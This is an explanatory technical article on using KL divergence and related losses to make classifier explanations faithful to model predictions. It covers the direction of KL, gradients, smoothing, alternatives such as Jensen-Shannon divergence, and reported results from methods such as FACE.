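# KL divergence as a training loss that ties a model's explanations to its predictions

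## What is being matched, and what KL divergence measures

A neural network that classifies text or images assigns a probability to each possible label. For a film review, it might assign 80% to "positive" and 20% to "negative". An explanation of that output is smaller and easier to read than the network. It can be a few words from the review, a heat map over all its words, a simplified copy of the network's internal state, or a sentence in English. Ordinary training rewards correct answers but does not tie explanations to outputs, so an explanation produced afterwards can be wrong about how the network reached its answer.

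Several methods use the training loss, the quantity that training minimises, to tie a model's explanations to its predictions. The model's probabilities from the full input are the prediction distribution, p. The simplest methods also run the explanation alone through a network to get a second set of probabilities, the explanation output, q. They then penalise the gap between p and q, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced into statistics in 1951.

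### Faithfulness and plausibility

Tying explanations to predictions is meant to make the explanations faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. To show that the two can differ, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system than without it, because highlighted punctuation suggests a wrong answer, but none of the highlights show what the classifier actually used. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify and so lose information, and they ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

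People who know a subject well seem especially prone to judge explanations by plausibility. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) showed fictional image classifiers to 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, each classifier with a highlighted picture and a stated faithfulness score. Participants with the relevant expertise based their trust much more on whether the highlight fitted what they already knew than on the score.

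Two measures of faithfulness recur throughout this literature. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined them for a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting evidence. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and let r be the words that the explanation picks out:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

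sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If the words in r mattered, deleting them should lower the model's confidence, so a high comprehensiveness score is good. If those words are enough by themselves, keeping only them should change the confidence little, so a low sufficiency score is good, despite its name.

The ERASER results on film reviews show that a more plausible explanation is not always more faithful. DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights, which a network uses to weigh each word when it sums up a text, with LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input. Attention agreed better with the words people had marked, scoring 0.417 against LIME's 0.280 on a measure of ranking accuracy. LIME did better on comprehensiveness, with 0.187 against 0.129, and the two were nearly equal on sufficiency, with 0.093 for LIME and 0.097 for attention.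 Random scores gave 0.058 for comprehensiveness and 0.330 for sufficiency.

### The divergence, with one example

Suppose an explanation keeps ten words of a 200-word review. On the whole review the model gives p = (0.8, 0.2) for positive and negative; on the ten words alone it gives q = (0.6, 0.4). The KL divergence takes, for each label, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and averages these logarithms with p as the weights:

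KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms, the positive label contributes 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) = 0.230 and the negative label contributes 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4) = −0.139, for a sum of 0.092. Single terms can be negative, but the sum never is, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. KL divergence is also not symmetric. Swapping p and q here gives 0.105, but the difference between the two directions can be much larger, so the choice of direction affects what training produces.

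*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (Chodrow, 2017) treats the divergence as surprise per observation. If someone believes that a deck has equal shares of all four suits, but a prankster has removed the black cards, the divergence is 0.69. The chance that a full deck would yield a run of 100 cards like the one drawn is then about e^(−100 × 0.69), or one in 10³⁰. By the same rule, a divergence of 0.092 means that 100 labels drawn from p would look like a roughly 1-in-10,000 event to someone who believed q (the rule gives only the dominant factor, so the true chance is somewhat smaller). *Notes on Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Likelihood Theory* (Shlens, 2014) reaches the same interpretation through likelihood: in the long run, the divergence is minus the logarithm of the average likelihood per observation under q.

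Sufficiency and KL divergence both compare the model's output on the full input with its output on the explanation alone, but they differ in what they count as an error. The sufficiency of the ten words is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the ten words had produced (0.95, 0.05), sufficiency would have been −0.15, which on a lower-is-better scale is better than a perfect match. The KL divergence would have been 0.14, worse than for the original output. An explanation that makes the model more certain than it was on the full input also misrepresents the model, and only KL divergence penalizes that error.

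Many papers in this field minimise cross-entropy or maximise log-likelihood, and never write a KL term at all. The three come to the same thing under one condition. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y) with p as the weights. Writing log(p/q) as log p − log q splits it into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(y) · log q(y) = H(p) + KL(p || q)

Here H(p) = −Σ p(y) · log p(y) is the entropy of p, which measures how undecided p is. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.592, the sum of 0.500 entropy and 0.092 divergence. As long as p stays fixed, training can reduce only the divergence, because the entropy doesn't depend on q. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers KL(p || q), known as the forward direction. Raising the log-likelihood has the same effect, because it is the same sum without the minus sign.

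Ordinary classifier training is a special case. The target puts all its probability on the correct label, so its entropy is zero and the cross-entropy equals the KL divergence, as *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) points out. Explanation training replaces the correct label with the model's own predicted probabilities. For instance, *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) maximises log-probabilities computed from a few selected features, weighted by the probabilities of the model under study. This is equivalent to minimising forward KL, up to a constant, though the objective contains no KL term. The target therefore includes the model's mistakes, so an explanation of a wrong answer has to reproduce that answer.

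### Distributions over the same outcomes

Each term of the sum needs a p(y) and a q(y) for the same y. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) defines the divergence for two distributions "on the same probability space". An attention map over the review spreads a total of one over 200 words, while the prediction distribution spreads it over two labels. The prediction distribution has no p("dreadful") to compare with the attention on the word "dreadful". If the review were cut to two words, the sum could be computed, but it would arbitrarily pair the first word with "positive", so the result would be meaningless.

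One way round this is to turn the explanation into label probabilities by running it through a network. This can be done by masking every word outside the explanation, replacing an internal state with a simplified one, or keeping a single component and silencing the rest. The output q then covers the same labels as p. The next choice is how much of p to match. *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which explains image classifiers through concepts such as "bed" and "pillow", distinguishes matching the model's full set of scores from matching only its predicted class, and ranks the first as more faithful. In the film review example, if only the predicted class is the target, the best possible explanation output is (1, 0), which hides the model's uncertainty.

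A second construction compares two importance maps over the same words or pixels, each scaled to sum to one. The reference map may come from human annotators or from another explanation method. Raw gradients can be negative, so they must be converted first, and taking absolute values discards whether a word counted for or against the label. A more serious problem is that neither map is a prediction, so a classifier's map can match the annotators' exactly and still have little to do with its output. DeYoung and colleagues point out that agreement with human-marked evidence measures plausibility, not whether the model relied on those words.

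A written explanation needs a reader to turn it into a prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, which they credit to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim. People see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and guess what the model decided. If the reader gives probabilities instead of a single guess, those probabilities form a distribution q over the labels. A second language model can take the person's place. But a reader who sees the review can probably guess "positive" without the explanation, so a small divergence may not be due to the explanation at all. A fair test would have to compare the reader's guesses with and without the explanation.

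An alignment loss is a training term that pulls two distributions together. "Alignment" here does not refer to human values, as it usually does in AI safety. It also differs from the usage of Han and colleagues, who call an explanation aligned when it fits prior knowledge, for example when an explanation of a dog detector highlights the dog. If the detector relies on grass instead, a faithful explanation highlights the grass. That explanation is unaligned in Han and colleagues' sense, but its alignment loss is low if the grass alone reproduces the detector's output.

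### The general loss

With some terms missing in some methods, the losses share one form:

loss = task loss + λ · D(p, q) + μ · size

D is the divergence, λ and μ are weights that the researcher sets, and size is how much the explanation keeps, such as the number of words.

The task loss measures error on the real labels. It matters when training can change the model, because a useless classifier that answers 50/50 to everything has zero divergence: its output is the same on any part of any input. When the model's weights are fixed, the task loss is constant and researchers drop it. The divergence term stops the explanation from being short but irrelevant.

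The size penalty rules out the opposite shortcut, which is to keep the whole review. Keeping every word makes q equal p, so every divergence is zero and choosing a different one doesn't help. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) states the goal of feature selection as finding a minimal subset of features that gives the same prediction as the full input. Without "minimal", the full input would meet that goal. The table continues the film-review example with λ set to 1, and assumes that the model answers 50/50 when it sees no words.

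| Explanation | q | KL(p, q) | Total, μ = 0.0001 | Total, μ = 0.001 | Total, μ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review (200 words) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 4.000 |
| Ten words | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.092 | 0.093 | 0.102 | 0.292 |
| No words | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

The whole review scores best at the smallest weight μ on explanation size, the empty explanation scores best at the largest, and the ten words score best only in between. Readers therefore learn very little from a divergence reported without the size of the explanation. Many researchers avoid tuning μ by fixing the size. Chen and colleagues allow a set number of features, and Ramaswamy and colleagues use 16 concepts in their main experiments, arguing that people can reason with only a small number. Jethani and colleagues regard a size penalty and a hard limit as two versions of the same constrained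 problem. Comparing one map with another requires no size penalty, because the reference map already determines how concentrated the other should be.

### Which side moves

A gap between p and q can close from either end, and the methods divide over which end training moves.

Chen and colleagues keep the original model fixed and train the explainer, so the target is the output of an existing model. If the divergence stays large, it may be that no ten words of the review are enough to reproduce that output. Chen and colleagues cannot in general compute what the original model would predict from a few features, so they train a second network to make that prediction, and the q in their loss comes from this network. A small divergence therefore shows that the selected features and the second network can together reproduce the original model's output, but not that the original model used those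 features.

Ismail and colleagues do the reverse. Their rule for choosing features is fixed (mask the ones with the smallest gradients), and training changes the model until its outputs on masked and unmasked inputs agree. The explanation may then be faithful to the retrained model but reveal little about the original. Minimising KL divergence is also no longer equivalent to minimising cross-entropy, because p is no longer fixed. *Regularizing cross entropy loss via minimum entropy and K-L divergence* (2025) observes that if the target's entropy could vary, minimising cross-entropy would minimise that entropy too. For example, if q is held at (0.6, 0.4), setting p equal to q brings the KL divergence to zero and leaves a cross-entropy of 0.673, while p = (1, 0) lowers the cross-entropy to 0.511. A method that changes the model and uses cross-entropy would therefore push the model towards overconfidence.

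Other designs train the explainer and the predictor together. In one that DeYoung and colleagues describe, one network picks words from a text and another predicts the label from those words alone. There is no earlier model to match, so the training target is the correct label. DeYoung and colleagues count such explanations as faithful by construction, because the second network receives no other input. Jethani and colleagues disagree, because networks trained together can learn to encode the label in the choice of words, so that the words themselves hardly matter.

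## Which distribution comes first, and what can replace KL

Swapping p and q barely changed the divergence in the two-label film-review example, but with three labels the swap can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

Suppose a classifier sorts reviews into positive, neutral and negative, and gives one review p = (0.60, 0.39, 0.01), so positive and neutral are both plausible and negative is almost ruled out. Explanation A keeps one set of words and yields q = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). Explanation B keeps a different set and yields q = (0.40, 0.30, 0.30). Forward KL(p || q) is 1.13 nats (natural-log units) for A and 0.31 for B, so B has the lower loss. Reverse KL(q || p) is 0.44 for A and 0.78 for B, so A has the lower loss.

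The difference comes from the weights. Forward KL weights each label by p, so the neutral label that A has lost adds 0.39 × log(0.39/0.01) = 1.43 to A's loss. The negative label that B has added contributes only 0.01 × log(0.01/0.30) = −0.03, so B's loss comes only from the probability that the negative label took from the other two. Reverse KL weights each label by q, so the added negative label contributes 0.30 × log(0.30/0.01) = 1.02 to B's loss, while A's lost neutral label contributes −0.04. Forward KL therefore penalizes losing an outcome that the model thought likely, while reverse KL penalizes adding one that the model had nearly excluded. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from a textbook on training language models with human feedback, likewise explains that when the trained model comes first, the penalty falls on probability placed where the reference model would not place it.

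Which error is worse depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who sees only A would think the classifier was sure and miss that neutral was a close second, while someone who sees only B would think negative was a real possibility. Forward KL seems the better default if the explanation is meant to show how confident the model was.

The order also matters in practice when there are too many outcomes to sum over, as with whole sentences. KL is then estimated by averaging over samples from the first distribution. For forward KL, these come from the original model and researchers can collect them once if that model is fixed, while reverse KL needs fresh samples from the explanation side every time training changes it.

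### How each direction corrects an error

Training adjusts q through the logits, the raw scores z that a network turns into probabilities with the softmax function. Raising the logit of label i increases log q for that label by 1 − q_i per unit and lowers log q for every other label by q_i. Substituting this into the two divergences gives their gradients:

forward: ∂KL(p || q)/∂z_i = q_i − p_i

reverse: ∂KL(q || p)/∂z_i = q_i · [ log(q_i/p_i) − KL(q || p) ]

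A negative gradient means that training raises the logit. For A's neutral label, the forward gradient is 0.01 − 0.39 = −0.38. The reverse gradient is 0.01 × (−3.66 − 0.44) = −0.041, about a ninth as strong. If the neutral label's probability falls further, to 0.0001, and the positive label gains the difference, the forward gradient grows slightly to −0.39 but the reverse gradient shrinks to −0.0009. The logarithm grows in magnitude as q_i falls, but the factor q_i in front of it shrinks much faster. Reverse KL therefore gives an explainer almost no gradient to recover a label it drops early in training.

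Reverse KL corrects the opposite error more strongly than forward KL does. Its gradient for B's negative label is 0.79, compared with 0.29 for forward KL. Increasing the weight λ on the divergence doesn't remove the imbalance, because λ multiplies both corrections equally.

### Zeros in human maps

When a loss compares importance maps, the order of the two maps can determine whether the divergence is finite. Annotators usually mark only a few words, so most entries in a human map are zero. In a ten-word sentence with two marked words, for example, the human map might put 0.5 on each marked word, while the model's attention might put 0.4 on each and spread the remaining 0.2 evenly over the other eight words.

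With the human map first, the unmarked words drop out of the sum because their weight is zero, and the divergence is log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. With the human map second, the divergence is infinite because every unmarked word causes a division by zero. The same applies to label distributions. If three annotators choose among three labels, at least one label gets no votes unless each annotator picks a different one.

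Smoothing fixes reverse KL by giving each unmarked word a small share, but the loss then depends on the size of that share. In the ten-word example, a share of one thousandth gives a reverse KL of 0.47, one millionth gives 1.85, and one billionth gives 3.23. Researchers who report a reverse KL against human maps should also report the share they used.

Putting the human map first avoids the problem, but the loss then doesn't depend on which irrelevant words get the stray attention. If the stray 0.2 all sat on one irrelevant word, the forward divergence would still be 0.22. The reverse divergence, smoothed by giving each irrelevant word a share of 0.001, would rise from 0.47 to 0.89.

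### Stopping the gradient on one side

The gradients above assume that only q changes, which is true when the original model's weights are fixed. If training changes the model itself, p and q come from the same weights, and the loss can also fall because p moves towards q. For forward KL, the gradient on the logits behind p is p_i · [log(p_i/q_i) − KL(p || q)]. With explanation A, that is −0.98 for positive and +0.99 for neutral, while the gradients on the logits behind q are only +0.38 and −0.38. The loss therefore pushes harder on the logits of the full prediction than on those of the explanation. Training would make the classifier more confident that this review is positive, to match a bad explanation.

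A stop-gradient on p prevents this by treating p as a constant when the update is computed, so the loss changes only q. Minimising KL divergence is then equivalent to minimising cross-entropy again. Stopping the gradient on q instead would train the full prediction to match the explanation.

Even with a stop-gradient, p drifts from one step to the next because each update changes weights that both outputs share. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), which trains a text classifier together with a network that scores the input words, has a version of this problem. The label the classifier predicts keeps changing during training, so *UNIREX* computes its comprehensiveness loss for the correct label instead.

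### Temperature

Researchers can also soften both distributions before comparing them by dividing the logits by a temperature T. Values above 1 flatten a distribution, so small probabilities count for more. At T = 2, the classifier's output (0.60, 0.39, 0.01) becomes roughly (0.52, 0.42, 0.07), and A's neutral label rises from 0.01 to 0.08, which gives that label more weight in reverse KL.

| Temperature | Forward KL, A | Forward KL, B | Reverse KL, A | Reverse KL, B |
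|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

At T = 2, reverse KL no longer distinguishes the two explanations, and at T = 3 it is lower for B (0.14 versus 0.16). Forward and reverse KL agree more closely as the distributions get flatter. But raising T also means that the loss no longer compares the probabilities the model actually outputs.

### The order in published losses

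Published losses use both orders. The table gives the order for losses with an explicit KL term. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a network to mask most of an image while keeping a fixed classifier's output the same. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active features. The attention example comes from *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019).

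| Loss | Written first | Written second |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching (Suhail and colleagues) | output on the full image | output on the masked image |
| Sufficiency in UNIREX, credited to Ismail and colleagues' saliency guided training | output on the kept words | output on the full text |
| End-to-end SAEs (Braun and colleagues) | output with the SAE inserted | original output |
| Attention supervision (Zhong and colleagues) | human map | model's attention |
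| Plausibility in UNIREX | extractor's word scores | human map |

None of these four papers gives a reason for the order of its distributions. Chan and colleagues offer their two KL terms only as alternatives to the losses in their main experiments. Their plausibility term, as written, puts a human map of ones and zeros second, so it is infinite whenever the extractor gives any weight to an unmarked word.

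The direction of KL in the entry for end-to-end SAEs is uncertain. Braun and colleagues write the term as KL(ŷ, y), where ŷ is the output with the SAE inserted and y is the original output. In standard mathematical notation, this is reverse KL. But the arguments may follow the order used in code, which would make it forward KL. PyTorch's KL divergence function takes the log-predictions first and the targets second, as a code sample in Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer* illustrates, and it computes KL(target || prediction). The paper's abstract names the original model first, which fits forward KL but doesn't settle the question. Anyone who reimplements a loss from such a formula could easily train with the wrong direction.

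### Evidence on direction

Two papers from 2026 treat the direction of KL as a choice. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies hate-speech detection, where annotators often disagree about both the label and the words that justify it. It uses about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, each with three annotators, and about 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, each with two. In one set of runs, a BERT classifier (a mid-sized text network) learns to predict the share of annotators who chose each label, while a second loss term pulls its attention towards a map of how many annotators marked each word. The paper tests soft cross-entropy (cross-entropy against the annotators' shares), squared error, KL with the human distribution first, and inverse KL with the model's distribution first.

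Their results table shows only the best configurations, and none of them uses inverse KL. This suggests that inverse KL did worse, but the table doesn't show by how much. The reported configurations are below, with a baseline trained on majority votes. Token F1 measures overlap with the words that people marked, and higher is better in every column.

| Training target and loss | Token F1, English | Comprehensiveness, English | Token F1, Portuguese | Comprehensiveness, Portuguese |
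|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote; cross-entropy for labels, squared error for maps | 0.651 | 0.417 | 0.745 | 0.454 |
| Annotator shares; "soft loss" | 0.474 | 0.332 | 0.322 | 0.142 |
| Annotator shares; KL, human first | 0.681 | 0.406 | 0.655 | 0.388 |

The last two rows give reason to doubt any comparison of this kind. The "soft loss" appears to be soft cross-entropy, which is equivalent to forward KL when the human target is fixed. The two rows should therefore nearly match, but token F1 differs by 0.21 in English and by 0.33 in Portuguese. Some other detail must be responsible, such as how the code scales the maps, the base-2 logarithm in the KL term (which makes its gradients 1.44 times larger), or chance, since each configuration ran with a single random seed. If two nearly equivalent losses can score so differently, a difference between forward and inverse KL in one run each would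 be weak evidence about the effect of direction.

The printed formula for inverse KL also has no smoothing term, so words that no annotator marked would make it infinite. A working version has to add a constant or leave those words out, and the results of the inverse runs would depend on which. For evaluation rather than training, Muscato and colleagues do explain their choice of measure. They score predicted label shares with Jensen-Shannon divergence because it is symmetric and bounded.

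In the other paper, *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) argue for a particular order, but for the opposite task. They want an image classifier to ignore misleading context, such as the background behind a dog. They train one network to recognise the breed and a second to recognise the background. For each, they compute a Grad-CAM heat map, which uses gradients to highlight the image regions that influence a prediction. The loss rewards differences between the two maps.

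The KL version puts the background network's map first and the breed network's map second. A large divergence then means that the breed map approximates the background map poorly, which is the separation that Medina and colleagues want. They regard the opposite order as less informative, since a large divergence could then simply mean that the background network had trained too little to produce a good map.

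That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't deal with zeros. The method rescales each heat map so that its lowest pixel is exactly zero. Without smoothing, the divergence is infinite whenever the background map is positive at a pixel where the breed map is zero, even if the maps overlap almost everywhere else. The opposite order has the same problem. Training to maximise the divergence pushes the maps towards such infinite values, rather than away from them as minimising would.

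The experiments also did not test this argument, because they used KL in only one order. The first round screened 11 similarity measures on two benchmarks: coloured digits, and birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. The score was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and context where the classifier does worst. With balanced sampling, KL reached 66.3% on the digits and 82.7% on the birds. The top three measures on each benchmark went on to the final round. KL did not qualify, missing by about 0.2 percentage points on the digits.

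### What can replace KL

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and averages KL(p || m) and KL(q || m). The midpoint is positive wherever p or q is, so zeros in either distribution never make the divergence infinite. Its maximum is log 2, or about 0.69. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of outcomes. Top-label cross-entropy is −log q for the label the model ranks first, and ignores how q divides the rest among the other labels.

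Another option is to mix the two directions of KL. PyTorch documents a loss that does this for training one language model to imitate another. Its ratio parameter gives reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1, and defaults to 0.5. A mixture is still infinite if either direction is infinite.

The table applies each measure to explanations A and B. The last two columns show how strongly each measure pushes up the logit of the neutral label that A lost and pushes down the logit of the negative label that B added. These are the logits that most need correcting.

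| Measure | A | B | Prefers | Push to restore neutral in A | Push to remove negative in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 1.13 | 0.31 | B | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Reverse KL | 0.44 | 0.78 | A | 0.041 | 0.79 |
| Equal mixture | 0.79 | 0.55 | B | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.14 | 0.10 | B | 0.016 | 0.089 |
| Total variation | 0.38 | 0.29 | B | 0.010 | 0.21 |
| Top-label cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.92 | A | −0.010 | 0.30 |

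Jensen-Shannon divergence and total variation rank the explanations in the same order as forward KL, but they restore a lost label no faster than reverse KL does, because their gradients also contain the factor q_i, which is 0.01 for A's neutral label. A measure can therefore work well for scoring finished explanations but poorly for training them. Of the options in the table, only forward KL and the mixture correct both errors with comparable force.

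Top-label cross-entropy pushes the neutral label down further, because it is lowest at (1, 0, 0). Suhail and colleagues add this term to their forward KL. With equal weights on the two terms, the best output for the example moves from p to (0.80, 0.195, 0.005). In one of their examples, the classifier is more confident about the masked image than about the original. They attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background, but the cross-entropy term would favour overconfidence anyway.

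Absolute error can avoid that bias. Chan and colleagues describe a version that takes the absolute difference between two cross-entropies for the correct label, one computed from the kept words and one from the full text. If positive is correct, the loss is 0.49 for A and 0.41 for B, so A's excess confidence counts as an error. But the loss depends only on the correct label's probability, so it would not change if the probabilities of neutral and negative were swapped. Their preferred loss is one-sided. It penalises kept words that do worse than the full text on the correct label, and continues to reward words that do better until the advantage reaches a set margin. That suits a classifier that should perform well on its explanations, but it doesn't require the two outputs to match.

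In Medina and colleagues' final experiments, the choice of substitute for KL mattered little on one benchmark and a great deal on another. They compared mean absolute error between heat maps with Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence. On the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 67.6% with absolute error and 66.9% with Jensen-Shannon distance. On a harder benchmark of generated dog pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds, it was 66.3% with absolute error and 38.0% with Jensen-Shannon distance. The 38.0% result had a standard deviation of 36 points over three runs, so the Jensen-Shannon version was unstable rather than consistently worse. Both losses push heat maps apart, and their ranking may not hold for losses that pull distributions together.

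## The case for fitting explanations to a fixed model's outputs

Some researchers freeze a model's weights before training an explanation so that training cannot make the model easier to explain. The loss can then fall only if the explanation gets better at reproducing the model's output. If a large divergence remains after training, the explanation is missing something that affects the output.

This approach also explains the model that people actually use, and it needs no human annotations.

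Ramaswamy and colleagues used 16 concepts to explain a classifier's scores for 20 types of scene, then measured how far the explanation's scores were from the model's. The average Euclidean distance was 2.20 with graded concept values and 4.12 with yes-or-no labels. When they trained the explanation to match only the predicted class, the distances rose to 23.80 and 60.43. Some of that rise is unsurprising, since matching a class does not fix the scale of the scores. But the results show that an explanation trained to match the model's predicted class can still misrepresent the rest of its output.

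The argument makes matching outputs a necessary condition for a complete explanation. It doesn't follow that an explanation with matching outputs is faithful.

### How FACE works

Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, apply the argument to image classifiers. Their method explains one class at a time through concepts that it finds in the network's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. The steps are:

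1. Collect at least 1,000 images that the network correctly assigns to the class, and cut them into crops with a 64-pixel window.
2. Run each crop through every layer except the last. The resulting activations, 512 non-negative numbers per crop in the network ResNet-34, form one row of a matrix A.
3. Approximate A by a product UWᵀ in which neither factor has negative entries. Each of the 25 columns of W is a concept, and each row of U gives the strength of the 25 concepts in one crop.
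4. Pass A and its reconstruction UWᵀ through the frozen final layer, called the classifier head, and a softmax. A gives p and the reconstruction gives q.
5. Adjust U and W to lower the loss, resetting any negative entry to zero after each update.

loss = ½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL(p || q)

The limit of 25 concepts replaces a size penalty. Bhusal and colleagues then rank each concept by how much of the variation in the model's output it explains, and illustrate it with image crops. For rabbit pictures, their top concept is body fur, while CRAFT, an earlier method, ranks the head first.

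### What reconstruction error guarantees

CRAFT and a similar method, ICE, also factorise activations, but they minimise only the reconstruction error. Bhusal and colleagues argue that a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a small error in the output. If the rebuilt activations are off by δ, the class scores are off by δ multiplied by the head's weights. Large weights can turn a small δ into a large change in the scores, and so in the probabilities.

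Suppose two classes are tied at 50%, the difference between their weight vectors has length 2, and the reconstruction error δ has length 1. If δ is at right angles to that difference, the prediction stays at 50%. If δ points along it, one class rises to 88%. The size of the reconstruction error is the same in both cases, but the KL divergence is zero in the first and 0.43 in the second.

Reconstruction error does limit the error in the class scores, because the head's fixed weights can stretch an error only by a certain maximum factor. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error in the class scores is at most this factor times the reconstruction error. In the paper's test of a ResNet-50 just before its final layer, the actual error was about a quarter of that limit, partly because most of the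 reconstruction error lay in directions to which the head is insensitive.

A more defensible case for FACE is that reconstruction error counts errors equally whether or not they change the model's output. With only 25 concepts, some error is unavoidable, and the KL term should push it into directions that don't affect the output.

### What the FACE experiments found

Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (everyday scenes) and 4,000 from four hair and hat categories of CelebA (faces). They used only images the classifier classified correctly, so the experiments don't show how well FACE explains misclassifications.

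They also measured concept deletion (how far accuracy falls as they remove the most important concepts) and concept insertion (how quickly it recovers as they add those concepts to a blank representation). Higher is better for both. The results below are for ResNet-34.

| Dataset | Method | Reconstruction error | KL | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
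| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

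ICE has the lowest reconstruction error on every dataset, but its KL divergence is always higher than FACE's. This supports the claim that similar activations can produce different outputs. The top label can also change. On COCO's train class, CRAFT's reconstructed activations kept the correct label for only 40% of images, compared with 100% for FACE's.

It is less clear that the KL term produced FACE's advantage. An appendix reports an average KL of 0.302 on ImageNet at every weight λ tested from 10⁻²⁵, which effectively switches the KL term off, up to 10⁻⁵. Bhusal and colleagues used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet when they varied the number of concepts. At that weight, the KL term adds about 0.000003 to the loss, and training stops once the total loss changes by less than 0.001 between steps.

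Larger weights made the KL worse, raising it to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. Increasing λ can't raise the KL at the true minimum, so the optimiser must have missed that minimum in some runs. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching probabilities over 1,000 classes is hard. They don't explain why the appendix gives 0.302 when their main result for the same network and dataset is 0.220. The difference matters because CRAFT's 0.240 lies between the two.

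The starting values of U and W had a large effect. For the golf class, taking them from a standard matrix decomposition gave a KL of 0.09 and a deletion score of 0.92, while random values gave 1.49 and 0.39. Some of the gap between FACE and the older methods could therefore come from how each is optimised.

Bhusal and colleagues also replaced forward KL with reverse KL on ImageNet. Forward KL did better, with a deletion score of 0.891 against 0.875. That gap is not much larger than the spread between runs (a standard deviation of 0.011 for forward KL). Squared error on the class scores did worse than both, at 0.824.

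The best evidence that the KL term can work comes from CelebA. The term had a weight of 10⁵ there in the same experiment on the number of concepts, and FACE's KL in the main results is about a fifth of CRAFT's. But the deletion score rose only from 0.604 to 0.635, a gain smaller than the standard deviation of CRAFT's score (0.036). On ImageNet, the deletion score improved a lot even though KL improved only slightly. If matching outputs were making the concepts more faithful, larger KL gains should come with larger deletion gains. Bhusal and colleagues attribute the low deletion scores on CelebA to the dataset having only four classes.

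A larger test, on 500 ImageNet classes, confirmed FACE's lead over the older methods on deletion but did not show that a KL term is needed. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026), FACE scored 0.939 on deletion, CRAFT 0.808 and ICE 0.545. The paper's own method, LAD, uses an image-text model to estimate where named concepts such as "pointy ears" appear, then fits the activations using reconstruction error alone. LAD preserved the model's top label essentially every time. It scored 0.902 on deletion, and 0.973 on insertion against FACE's 0.952. The paper reports agreement on the top label but not KL, so LAD may still distort the other probabilities.

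### What a small divergence guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues justify the KL term with Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can move for a given divergence. With natural logarithms, it is:

Σ |p(y) − q(y)| ≤ √( 2 · KL(p || q) )

To derive it, take any group of classes, and let a be its total probability under p and b its total under q. Merging classes can never increase KL, so KL(p || q) is at least the divergence between (a, 1 − a) and (b, 1 − b). That two-way divergence is in turn at least 2(a − b)². To see why, subtract 2(a − b)² from it. The result is zero when b = a, and its slope in b is

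(b − a) · ( 1/(b(1 − b)) − 4 )

b(1 − b) is at most ¼, so the second factor is never negative and the result never decreases as b moves away from a in either direction. Therefore |a − b| ≤ √(KL/2) for every group of classes. The summed absolute difference is twice the largest such gap, which gives the inequality.

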